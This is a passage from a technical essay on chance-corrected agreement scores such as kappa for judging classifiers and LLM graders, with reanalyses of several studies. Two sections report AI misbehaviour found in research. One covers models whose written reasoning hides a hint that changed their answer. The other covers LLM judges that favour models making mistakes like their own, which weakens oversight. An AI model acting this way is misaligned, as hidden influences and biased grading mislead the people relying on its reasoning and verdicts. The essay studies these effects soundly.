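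κ = (0.85 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.775

The gap is 7.5 points. In general, the chance correction lowers a score by

A − κ = (1 − A) × p_e / (1 − p_e)

which makes it possible to check all three benchmarks. JudgeBench and RewardBench have two verdicts, so chance agreement should be close to one half if the better answer is equally often first and second.

| Benchmark | Average exact match | Assumed p_e | Gap that chance explains | Reported gap |
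|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 83.1% | 1/3 | 8.5 points | 38.6 points |
| JudgeBench | 79.1% | 1/2 | 20.9 points | 23.7 points |
| RewardBench | 91.2% | 1/2 | 8.8 points | 10.2 points |

Chance explains nearly all of the gap between exact match and κ on two of the benchmarks, but leaves 30 points unexplained on MT-Bench. If both measures covered the same items there, p_e would have to be between 66% and 72%, depending on the judge. If the three verdicts are equally common in the reference labels, however, p_e is exactly one third, whichever verdict the judge prefers.

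The ties are the likely cause. Norman and colleagues say that their exact match excludes every comparison that people called a tie. They describe no such exclusion for κ, which they calculate against the full set of human labels. If κ includes the ties and judges rarely declare one, it counts the judges' errors on those comparisons, which exact match leaves out.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose a judge never declares a tie, picks the first and second answers equally often, and is right on 85% of the comparisons where people had a preference.

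| Human verdicts that are ties | Agreement on all items | p_e | κ | Krippendorff's α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 68% | 40% | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| One third | 57% | 33% | 0.35 | 0.31 |

With 20% ties, the model gives a gap of 38 points, almost exactly the reported average. Counting the ties as errors accounts for 17 of those points, and correcting for chance accounts for the other 21.

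The last column provides a way to test this. Krippendorff's α is lower than κ when judges and people give the verdicts at different rates, as they would if people often declared ties and judges seldom did. On MT-Bench, α is lower than κ for all 21 judges, by 0.005 to 0.020. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the two are equal to three decimal places. Favouring whichever answer comes first could also make α differ from κ, but it can't be the main reason, because Claude Opus 4.6 has almost no such habit and its α is still 0.009 lower than its κ.

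This doesn't prove that ties cause the gap, but the individual verdicts that Norman and colleagues plan to release would settle the question. Chance agreement among three balanced verdicts can't be the cause. If it were, a judge with 85% exact match would be much worse at choosing between two answers than it seems. If ties are the cause, the judge chooses fairly well when people have a preference but fails to call a tie when they don't. A developer could fix that by asking for ties more clearly, or ignore it if ties don't matter.

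Norman and colleagues also write that the overstatement depends on the benchmark and not on the judge. Their JudgeBench results contradict this, since the gap ranges from 8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 38.5 for Mixtral 8x22B. Under the formula, the correction is larger for judges that make more errors.

### What kappa changed in that study, and what it missed

Judges' rankings change between benchmarks, and this has little to do with chance correction. Llama 3.3 70B ranks 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench by κ. It ranks 7th and 19th by exact match, so most of the drop occurs without κ.

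The usual way of loading RewardBench had a worse effect because it always puts the preferred answer first, which makes the human verdict the same for every item. Shuffling a judge's answers then doesn't change how often they match the human verdicts, so κ is zero for every judge, however good. Norman and colleagues had expected values no higher than 0.05 for this reason. After they randomised the order, κ ranged from 0.62 to 0.90. With the original order, κ alone would have made 21 capable judges look as if they were guessing, while exact match would have given 100% to a judge that always picked the first answer.

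High reliability was an equally unsafe sign of quality. The study measured how consistently each judge repeated its own verdicts, using α, which corrects for chance. Qwen 3 8B had the highest score, 0.992, but it also had the strongest preference for answers in a particular position, and its κ with the correct verdicts on JudgeBench was only 0.29. Chance correction removes only the agreement that random answers would produce, so a judge that consistently repeats the same bias can still score high.

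### Raw agreement and kappa in medicine

Researchers who compare language-model judges across studies often have to work with different measures of agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies that used language models to grade medical text. It summarises 13 that report raw agreement with experts (median 0.83) and 10 that report κ (median 0.78).

These medians come from different studies with different tasks, so the gap of about five points between them isn't a reliable measure of how much correcting for chance lowers agreement. In one study that reported both measures, raw agreement was 0.80 and κ was 0.59, 21 points lower. Li and colleagues attribute drops like this to one rating being much more common than the others. That may be the cause here, but the two figures imply chance agreement of 51%, which is also close to the 50% that an evenly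 split yes-or-no question would produce. Readers can't tell which explanation is right without the number of categories and their frequencies.

The review also describes a judge that matched at least one expert on 83% of the items but matched the majority of experts on only 51%. Part of this difference arises because the two measures have different chance levels. If two experts give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, any answer agrees with one of them, so a guesser scores above 50% on the at-least-one-expert measure. The study with the highest raw agreement in such a review may therefore be the one with the most lenient rule for counting a match, and κ calculated with an ordinary p_e wouldn't correct for that.

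### Two classifiers and one line of reasoning

Many current language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Safety researchers want to know whether this reasoning is faithful, meaning that it mentions what influenced the answer. In a common test, researchers add a hint towards a wrong answer to the question. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

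Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied different classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which one of 12 models had followed a hint. One, a pipeline, searched for phrases referring to the hint and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three language models. It classified 82.6% of the cases as faithful. Another, Claude Sonnet 4, was instructed to decide whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. It classified 69.7% as faithful.

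The pipeline and Claude agreed on 73.1% of the cases. Because both usually answer "faithful", shuffling their verdicts would produce 62.8% agreement, so κ is only 0.28. Neither is an answer key, and Young doesn't claim that either is correct, so it is useful that κ treats the two symmetrically. For the same reason, it is worth knowing the highest κ they could reach given how often each answers "faithful". We can calculate it from the counts Young gives for five kinds of hint.

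| Kind of hint | Agreement | p_e | κ | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.5% | 53.7% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 50.9% | 44.6% | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Unethical | 82.3% | 72.5% | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Metadata | 70.7% | 54.1% | 0.36 | 0.79 |
| Grader | 80.8% | 67.0% | 0.42 | 0.91 |

Correcting for chance changes how the hint types rank by agreement. The classifiers agree on 82% of the cases with unethical hints and 71% of those with metadata hints, but κ is almost the same for both, because they label nearly all the unethical-hint cases "faithful" and would often agree on them by chance.

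The top two rows both show "slight" agreement, but for different reasons. Sycophancy hints present the wrong answer as somebody's opinion. Of these 2,034 cases, the pipeline labeled the reasoning unfaithful in 56, and Claude did so in 54 of those 56 and another 883. The κ of 0.06 is about as high as it could be, given how much stricter one classifier is than the other. They seem to apply the same scale with different cut-offs, one based on whether the reasoning mentions the hint and the other on whether it relies on it. With consistency hints, κ is far below its maximum, so the classifiers label different cases unfaithful.

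Informedness (J) would be a poor choice for the sycophancy hints because it depends on which classifier we treat as correct. The pipeline has J = 0.06 when scored against Claude's verdicts, but Claude has J = 0.52 when scored against the pipeline's.

The choice of classifier affects the conclusions people draw about models. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 under the pipeline, with 98.9% of its reasoning judged faithful, and seventh under Claude, with 68.3%. No correction for chance would reconcile the two rankings. The low κ shows that the measurements differ, but readers need the counts to see how they differ.

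### From kappa to "unusable"

Researchers who study how people work often ask participants to explain their decisions, then tag each explanation with themes. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (Camporese, Massacci and Gong, 2026) tests whether language models can do this tagging, using 263 comments from students who had looked for security flaws in code. Four models decided which of nine tags applied to each comment, including tags for mentioning a line number or a possible attack.

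They call κ "chance-corrected accuracy" and point out that weather forecasters know the same formula as the Heidke skill score. With the most detailed instructions, the average results were:

| Model | Accuracy | κ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 0.26 |
| Claude 4 | 74% | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-Max | 86% | 0.61 |

The correction is clearly worth making here. Most tags don't apply to most comments, and the scores imply chance agreement of roughly 64%, so GPT-5's 74% is much less impressive than it looks. The model also sometimes gave every comment the same answer, which produces κ = 0 whatever the accuracy. With one earlier set of instructions, for example, it marked every comment as mentioning a variable or method.

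Camporese and colleagues then use the Landis and Koch bands to judge whether a model can replace a person. They label a model "hallucinate" if its κ is below zero, "unusable" if it is up to 0.2, and "limited" if it is up to 0.4. They say an unusable model "will almost always disagree with the human annotator".

For a rare tag, this description can be wrong. If a person and a model each apply a tag to 5% of the comments, but the model tags only a fifth of the comments that the person tags, κ is 0.16 even though the two agree on 92% of the comments. The label "hallucinate" fits even less well, because a slightly negative κ can result from chance alone and has nothing to do with inventing facts.

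The bands are also too narrow for the uncertainty in κ. For a tag that applies to half of 263 comments, a κ of 0.5 has a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 0.6, which is the full width of the "moderate" band. The interval is wider for rarer tags. Qwen3-Max's average of 0.61 counts as "substantial", but 0.59 would have counted as "moderate".

A more serious problem is that the human standard is probably too high. Camporese and colleagues say that models shouldn't face a higher bar than people, and they report κ values of 0.93 to 0.98 for human annotators. These values compare each annotator's tags with the decisions of a reviewer who was checking those same tags, and reviewers tend to leave a reasonable tag alone even if they would have chosen a different one. The models didn't have this advantage, because nobody reviewed their tags before the comparison. Two people who tagged the comments independently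 would probably have agreed less often, and their κ would have been a fairer target.

The models still have obvious weaknesses. All four had κ values of 0.44 or less at recognising unclear answers, on comments where the annotator and the reviewer agreed. Results like this make it reasonable to conclude that the models can't simply replace an annotator, and the names of the κ bands add no further support for that conclusion.

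### Do two models make the same mistakes?

Chance correction can also help compare two models with each other. If a company uses one model to check another, it matters whether they tend to fail on the same questions. Counting shared errors isn't enough, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they are both right or both wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the questions.

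An existing measure, error consistency, corrects for this by applying κ to whether each answer is right, instead of to the answers themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) points out that error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores how confident the models are. The paper's alternative, CAPA, compares the probabilities that the models assign to each option. Its observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random according to its own probabilities.

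For the expected agreement, Goel and colleagues couldn't use label frequencies as κ does. In a multiple-choice test, option A has a different meaning in every question, and the options could be listed in any order. They assume instead that an unrelated pair of models would have the same average accuracies and would spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer, and every question has K options, then

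p_e = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (K − 1)

CAPA then uses the usual formula, (observed − p_e) / (1 − p_e). When the models' probabilities aren't available, CAPA treats each answer as having a probability of 1.

Consider two models that each get 60 of 100 questions right, with ten options per question. They are both right on 50 questions and both wrong on 30.

| Same wrong answer | Error consistency | CAPA |
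|---|---|---|
| On none of the 30 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| On 20 of the 30 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| On all 30 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

Unrelated models would rarely choose the same wrong answer from many options, so each such match counts as strong evidence of similarity. A question with two options has only one wrong answer, and CAPA is then identical to error consistency if the models' answers are treated as certain.

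Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study favouritism in LLM judges. Nine judges graded open-ended answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher grades to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from a smaller model in its own family as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Llama scored 51%. The researchers also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which makes it harder to rely on one strong model to catch another's errors.

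A positive CAPA doesn't always mean that two models are similar, because all questions are equally hard for the hypothetical unrelated pair, while real questions vary in difficulty. Suppose half of the questions are so easy that every model gets them right, and each model has only a 20% chance on the others, independently of any other model. Each model is again right 60% of the time. With ten options, CAPA is 0.29, although the models share nothing except that the same questions are hard for both. Error consistency would be 0.67. A wrong option that all models tend to choose has a similar effect. CAPA is therefore safer for comparing pairs of models on the same questions than for judging whether a single pair is independent.

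The same idea applies to models that developers compress to run on cheaper hardware. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) argue that a compressed model may behave differently from the original even if its accuracy is unchanged. In their example, each version answers 75% of the questions correctly, but 15% of all questions changed from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right. Their main measure is the share of questions that both versions get right, here 60%. They also show how to calculate κ from whether each version's answers are right or wrong, which is the same as error consistency.

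In this example the two versions are both right or both wrong on 70% of the questions, compared with an expected 62.5% for unrelated models of the same accuracy, so κ is only 0.20. A compressed copy with the same accuracy as the original would be only slightly more similar to it than an unrelated model with 75% accuracy, which is not obvious from the two accuracies or the 60% overlap.

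## Should chance-corrected scores be standard in AI evaluation reports?

Norman and colleagues want anyone who validates an LLM judge to report kappa as the main figure. Land-cover mappers adopted kappa in the 1980s and have argued for decades about whether to drop it.

### Kappa in land-cover mapping

To make a land-cover map, a classifier labels each pixel of a satellite image as forest, water, wheat and so on. Mappers then check a sample of places against reference data and record the results in a confusion matrix. Accuracy is a poor measure for maps of change between two images, because little land changes and a map that shows no change anywhere is correct for nearly every pixel. Researchers began using κ in the early 1980s to deal with problems like this, and popular image-processing programs soon calculated it automatically.

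An early objection concerned the size of the correction. Foody (1992), in *On the Compensation for Chance Agreement in Image Classification Accuracy Assessment*, gave an example with 76.6% accuracy in which κ was 0.60 but two other corrections gave about 0.69. A score of 0.60 corresponds to a chance accuracy of 41.5%, while 0.69 corresponds to about 25%, the accuracy of uniform guessing among four categories.

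Pontius and Millones (2011), in *Death to Kappa*, went further and called five versions of kappa "useless, misleading and/or flawed" for the mapping work they had seen. Pontius had derived some of the five himself. They proposed splitting the error rate into two parts instead:

quantity disagreement = half the sum over all categories of |p_k − q_k|

allocation disagreement = (1 − A) − quantity disagreement

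Here p_k is the prevalence of category k and q_k is its prediction share. The photograph sorter from the first section labels 60% of its pictures "cat" when 50% are cats, and 10% "fox" when 20% are foxes. Its quantity disagreement is therefore 10%, and the remaining 30 percentage points of its error are allocation disagreement. For a map, quantity disagreement is the error in how much land each category covers, and allocation disagreement is the error in where that land is. Someone who only needs the total area of forest can ignore allocation disagreement.

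The split also works with 50 categories. The constant classifier has 60% quantity disagreement and no allocation disagreement, because all its errors come from using one label too often. The even-error and group-only classifiers have only allocation disagreement, at 90% and 80% respectively. The split doesn't show that the group-only classifier's errors are near misses.

In *Explaining the unsuitability of the kappa coefficient* (2020), Foody examined seven arguments that mappers give for κ. Three are true but apply equally to accuracy: both measures have versions for single categories, standard errors, and tests for comparing two maps. Two are false: that κ uses the whole confusion matrix and that it hardly depends on prevalence. The sixth, that scales exist for turning κ into words, fails because the scales are arbitrary. The seventh is that κ corrects for chance, which Foody considers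 unnecessary because a map label is either right or wrong, and a label that is right by luck is a "windfall gain".

Foody's numerical examples are a weaker argument against κ than he suggests. He points out that two-category maps with 95% accuracy can have any κ from −0.026 to 0.900. But the map with the lowest κ gets nothing right in the rare category, which covers 2.5% of the land. A map that left out that category would be more accurate, at 97.5%, so a κ below zero seems fair.

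In another example, accuracy and both recalls are about 95%, but κ is only about 0.6. Foody calls this classification very accurate, yet only 40 of the 87 places mapped as the rare category (46%) belong to it. That percentage shows the problem far more clearly than κ does, which supports Foody's advice but not his description of the map.

He is also right that κ makes a poor target. Mapping agencies often decide in advance what accuracy they need. A well-known American scheme from the 1970s specified 85%, with roughly equal accuracy in each category. An agency can't convert that target into κ until it knows the label frequencies. With 50 equally common categories, 85% accuracy corresponds to κ = 0.85. If one category covers 80% of the land, the other 49 share the rest evenly and the map uses every label at the right rate, the same accuracy corresponds to κ = 0.58.

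Foody recommends publishing the accuracy, the confusion matrix, details of the sample, and the recall and precision for each category. He would keep κ for occasional uses such as comparing several human interpreters.

Mappers have been slow to follow this advice. Foody cites a survey in which half of the relevant papers published after *Death to Kappa* still reported κ. In a 2019 review of 50 years of map assessment, Stehman and Foody describe the confusion matrix as a constant part of good practice, but Maxwell, in *Convolutional Neural Network*, found that studies using deep learning for mapping rarely published a complete one. Although these findings cover different sets of papers, they point to a risk that AI evaluators could keep reporting a compulsory summary score without publishing the confusion matrix needed to interpret it.

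### Ranking brain-computer interfaces by kappa

BCI Competition IV, held in 2008, ranked entries by κ in two tasks. Programs had to work out from brain recordings which movement a person was imagining, out of four in one task and two in the other. The winning scores were 0.57 and 0.60, which correspond to accuracies of about 68% and 80%.

The contest shows why a common scale is appealing, since 68% looks much worse than 80% until one allows for the number of choices. But the movements were about equally common, so κ ranked the entries within each task essentially as accuracy would have. The winners' κ values were similar, but by the formula that brain-computer researchers use, a four-way choice at 68% accuracy conveys about 0.58 bits of information, twice as much as a two-way choice at 80%.

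The organisers also calculated κ at every moment of each trial and used the highest value. This gives a guesser many chances to be lucky, so the expected score from guessing was somewhat above zero despite the correction for chance.

### A test against known reliability

Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) tested how well seven agreement measures predicted the reliability observed in experiments, in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*. In each of 384 sessions, two people rated 100 items. The sessions varied in the number of categories, how unevenly the categories occurred and how difficult the task was.

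Raw agreement accounted for the most variation in reliability (84%), while κ, Scott's π and Krippendorff's α accounted for the least (about 31%). Raw agreement overestimated reliability by 13 percentage points on average, while those three underestimated it by more than 31. Gwet's AC1 came closest to the actual values, and the uniform correction S also did better than κ.

Correcting for chance may not always improve a measure. Zhao and colleagues argue that κ, π and α are based on the assumption that raters guess deliberately and as often as possible, while people actually guess reluctantly, when an item is hard.

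A classifier may behave quite differently from the human raters in this experiment. If its training data are uneven, always falling back on the most common label can be a good strategy, which the experiment didn't test. The experiment's design also explains part of κ's poor result. κ falls when categories become uneven, even if the raters are just as skilled, so it can't closely track skill across sessions with different mixes of categories. Zhao and colleagues also compared people with each other rather than with an answer key, and they used far fewer than 50 categories.

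The experiment also gives little basis for choosing among the best-performing measures when there are dozens of categories, because raw agreement, AC1 and S are then almost equal. All three give the constant classifier a score of about 0.4.

### What a good measure should do

Another way to compare measures is to write down what they should do and prove which ones do it. Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues, in *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (2021), consider three properties especially important:

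- Constant baseline: random labels get the same expected score whatever the prevalences and however often each label appears, as long as they aren't all identical.
- Monotonicity: correcting an error raises the score.
- Distance: some linear rescaling of the measure behaves like the distance between two places, so that if A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C.

The third property matters when the answer key contains mistakes. If a classifier differs from the key on 5% of the items, and the key is wrong on 3%, the classifier is wrong on at most 8%. This reasoning works for accuracy but not for κ. But accuracy has no constant baseline, because random labels score better when they favour the common category.

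Gösgens and colleagues prove that no two-category measure can have all three properties. Suppose only one item in a test set is positive. A constant baseline requires random labels with one positive answer to score the same on average as random labels with two. The distance property limits how far apart the scores of similar sets of labels can be. Together, these two properties mean that a classifier that misses the positive item and raises two false alarms must score at least as well as one that misses it and raises only one, which violates monotonicity.

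Evaluators therefore have to give up at least one property, and Gösgens and colleagues advise against giving up monotonicity. For more than two categories, they prefer a symmetric version of balanced accuracy, which averages each category's recall with its precision, the share of the classifier's assignments to that category that are correct. This measure keeps every property they list except distance. A practical drawback with dozens of categories is that precision is undefined for any category the classifier never assigns.

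Opitz grades measures by the scores that guessing can get. A measure is chance-corrected if the best score from guessing depends only on the number of categories. The correction is strict if every guesser gets the same score, and complete if that score is also the same for any number of categories. The table applies these definitions to the constant classifier's test set. Opitz doesn't discuss S, but its grade follows from his definition.

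| Measure | Best expected score from guessing | Chance correction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | None |
| S | 0.388 | None |
| Macro F1 | 2% | Yes, but not strict |
| Balanced accuracy | 2% | Strict |
| κ and MCC | 0 | Complete |

By this definition, S isn't a chance-corrected measure even though its formula subtracts chance, while balanced accuracy qualifies without any subtraction. If a rule asked only for "a chance-corrected score", an evaluator could report S, which is 0.388 for a classifier that ignores its input.

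Opitz also finds that κ can rise when errors are added. If κ is positive, this can happen only when the test set grows. For example, the classifier has 82% accuracy and κ = 0.356 on 1,000 of the customer messages from the section on kappa. Suppose we add 100 complaints, spread evenly over the complaint categories, and the classifier gives each one a wrong complaint label, using those labels equally often. Accuracy falls to 74.5%, but κ rises to 0.370.

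This is because "other" now makes up a smaller share of both the messages and the answers, so shuffled answers would match less often. A higher κ on a new version of a benchmark therefore isn't enough to show that a system has improved.

### The case for a standard

Supporters can point to how easily uncorrected scores mislead. Powers argues that accuracy, recall and F1 don't allow meaningful comparisons between algorithms unless researchers control both the prevalences and the prediction shares. A standard corrected score would set chance performance at zero on every test, whether it had two categories or 50, and would give no credit for a constant answer. It would also show how far a result described as "five times chance" is from perfect accuracy.

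Chance-corrected scores put chance performance at zero on every task, which is useful when averaging results over tasks with different numbers of options, but they don't make the rest of the scale comparable. For example, the group-only classifier's κ ranges from 1 to 0.09 depending on how finely the evaluator divides the categories.

The best reason for a standard is that it would keep classifiers from scoring well by always giving the same answer, provided that it specifies κ, balanced accuracy or another measure that prevents this. This protection matters most when categories are uneven in size. In one experiment by Gösgens and colleagues, seven programs sorted sentences into five levels of positive or negative feeling. FastText came fifth on accuracy but second on both κ and balanced accuracy.

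A report can put a large ratio of accuracy to chance in perspective without using a chance-corrected score. "10% accuracy with 50 categories" already shows that the system is usually wrong, and most readers will find it easier to understand than κ = 0.08.

### The case against, and the replies

Collot and colleagues write that correcting for chance is "irrelevant when the ground truth is known", because it doesn't matter how a classifier arrived at a correct label. Foody says much the same about maps.

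Whether this objection succeeds depends on what the reader wants to know. Map users benefit from every correct pixel, including those classified correctly by chance. Readers of a benchmark result usually want to know how the system will perform on other items, which may have a different mix of categories. A system that is accurate only because it always names the most common category may lose that accuracy when the mix changes. Foody himself distinguishes the accuracy of a map from the diagnostic ability of the classifier that made it, and AI evaluations mostly concern that ability.

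Collot and colleagues' own recommendation, balanced accuracy, also has a fixed chance level. Their real objection is to corrections that depend on prevalence.

*Kappa and Rater Accuracy* also treats comparison with a standard and comparison between raters as different problems. In its model, which combines rater accuracy with random error, raw agreement depends only on the raters' accuracy and the number of categories, while κ also depends on category frequencies. This is a good reason not to compare κ across test sets with different category frequencies, but a weaker reason to prefer raw accuracy, because a real classifier's errors often favour the common categories, and its accuracy then depends on those frequencies too.

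A more serious obstacle is that corrected scores can disagree with each other. According to Xie (2013), different agreement measures often lead to conflicting conclusions from the same data. Gösgens and colleagues found the same when comparing six versions of a rain forecaster used by the Russian company Yandex. κ and balanced accuracy, which both have a constant baseline, disagreed about which of two versions was better in 58.9% of comparisons, while κ and plain accuracy disagreed in 37.5%. The choice between two corrected scores can therefore matter more than the decision to correct at all.

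Naming the formula prevents confusion between measures, and uncorrected measures need this just as much. Opitz describes two measures called "macro F1" that can differ by as much as 0.5. One team in a 2023 competition reported that it had developed its system with one of them, not realising that the organisers were using the other. But naming the formula doesn't stop an evaluator from picking the measure that favours a particular system. To prevent that, the evaluator has to choose the measure before seeing the results.

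On balanced test sets with many categories, correcting for chance hardly changes the score. ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, has 1,000 equally common categories. For one of the models that Gösgens and colleagues tested on it, accuracy was 86.46% and κ was 86.44%. Reporting κ as well in such cases takes up space, and readers may believe that the evaluator has ruled out problems that κ can't detect, such as shortcuts or errors in the answer key.

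The last objection is that a corrected score loses the plain meaning of accuracy. A company that knows a classifier labels 82% of its messages correctly can estimate how many it will have to relabel, but it can't do that from κ = 0.356. Supporters of correction can reply that 82% is misleading when always answering "other" would get 80%. A report can solve that problem without a formula by printing the 80% next to the 82%.

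These arguments support a less ambitious standard than the one Norman and colleagues propose. Every report on a classifier should give the accuracy it would get by always choosing the most common category. The report should add a corrected score when some categories are more common than others or when scores are averaged across tasks with different numbers of categories. It can omit the corrected score for a balanced test with dozens of categories.

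When two people label the same items, however, neither person's labels are the answer key, so there may be no accuracy to report, and κ is a reasonable default alongside raw agreement.

### What existing guidance asks for

Few guidelines require a chance-corrected score. In biomedical imaging, a consortium with members from more than 60 institutions developed its advice through rounds of surveys. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2021) lists the mistakes that the group wanted researchers to avoid, including ignoring differences in prevalence and overlooking that the upper limit of κ isn't equally attainable in every case.

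The same group's Metrics Reloaded framework, published in 2024, bases the choice of score on a description of the task. For sorting whole images into several categories, its options include accuracy, balanced accuracy, MCC, weighted kappa and a score that weights errors by their seriousness. It also calls for results by category. Matching scores to tasks fits the evidence better than making one score compulsory, although it gives evaluators more freedom to choose a flattering one.

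ISO/IEC TS 4213, a 2022 technical specification on measuring classification performance, is organised around the confusion matrix, accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and tests of statistical significance. The NIST report on statistical models, discussed in the section on baselines, is mainly about uncertainty. REFORMS, a 2024 checklist for scientific studies that use machine learning, includes items on justifying baselines and reporting the uncertainty of results. None of these documents requires κ, though all are compatible with reporting it.

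Norman and colleagues are the exception. Besides κ or α as the main figure, their protocol for LLM judges has four requirements:

- Show each pair of answers in both orders and report any preference for one position.
- Repeat the evaluation at least three times.
- Use at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on objectively correct answers.
- If a judge's verdicts are more than 95% reliable on repetition, check that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

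These are sensible checks, and most of them address faults that κ can't reveal. However, the protocol doesn't require reports to state the number of possible verdicts, how common each one is or how the evaluator treats ties. Without those details, readers can't tell why κ and raw agreement differ, which was the main difficulty in interpreting Norman and colleagues' own results.

Opitz recommends giving the measure's formula, explaining why the measure suits the task and reporting more than one number, for example accuracy and balanced accuracy. Of the 42 papers he surveyed that describe language-processing competitions, only ten gave a formula for their measure. Thirty-one gave no reason for choosing it or used a phrase like "as is standard", six gave a weak reason, and the remaining five gave a good one.

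The choice of measure affected who won a competition on the sentiment of tweets. The organisers ranked 37 systems by balanced accuracy. Among the top eight, one of the two joint winners was fifth on accuracy and fourth on κ, and the system with the highest accuracy was fifth on balanced accuracy. Opitz suggests naming several winners when no single measure is clearly the right one.

### A minimum report for the three example classifiers

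A short report can include most of what these guidelines and the mapping researchers recommend. The table assumes that each of the three example classifiers labelled 1,000 independent test items and that its results matched its true rates.

| Item | Even-error | Constant | Group-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of categories | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Largest category | 2% | 40% | 2% |
| Accuracy (95% interval) | 10% (8.3% to 12.0%) | 40% (37.0% to 43.1%) | 20% (17.6% to 22.6%) |
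| Best constant answer | 2% | 40% | 2% |
| κ | 0.082 | 0 | 0.184 |
| Recall by category | 10% in each | 100% in one, 0% in 49 | 20% in each |
| Confusion matrix | Errors spread evenly | One column filled | Errors only within the right group |

The even-error classifier's weakness is its low accuracy, which the third row shows. Its interval stays well above 2%, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the score. κ and the chance ratio add no information here, because both can be calculated from the accuracy when the categories are equally common.

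The constant classifier looks best of the three in the first three rows. The best constant answer is the simplest evidence that it is not, and κ and the recalls confirm this. The row for the largest category has the same percentages as the row for the best constant answer, so one of the two would be enough here.

κ is not always redundant on uneven test sets. In the section on kappa, a classifier that never labelled a message "urgent" and one that found every urgent message both had 80% accuracy, but their κ values were 0 and 0.545. With two categories, the recalls show this difference just as well. With 50, readers will want a summary, and κ or balanced accuracy can provide it.

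The group-only classifier always finds the right group, but only the last row shows this. In every earlier row, it looks like a somewhat better version of the even-error classifier. A matrix with 2,500 cells won't fit on a page, but the report can list the most common confusions or add the accuracy by group, which is 100% for this classifier, and publish the full matrix as a file.

Recall by category has another use. Readers can combine the recalls with the mix of categories they expect, provided that the classifier recognises each category equally well in the new setting. The photograph sorter finds 80% of cats, 50% of dogs and 25% of foxes, and its accuracy in the original test is 60%. On a collection with 20% cats, 30% dogs and 50% foxes, its accuracy would be

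0.2 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.5 × 25% = 43.5%

Neither the original accuracy nor κ is enough for this calculation.

With dozens of categories, however, individual recalls are often very imprecise. When there are too many categories to list, Opitz suggests reporting how much a score varies between them. For the even-error classifier with 20 test items per category, sampling alone would give the recalls a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so only a clearly larger standard deviation would suggest that some categories are really harder than others.

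Foody recommends McNemar's test for comparing two systems on the same items. The test depends only on how many items each system gets right and the other gets wrong, and even full confusion matrices for the two systems don't contain those counts. If evaluators publish every item's true label and each system's answer, readers can run the test, rebuild the matrices and calculate whichever corrected score they prefer.
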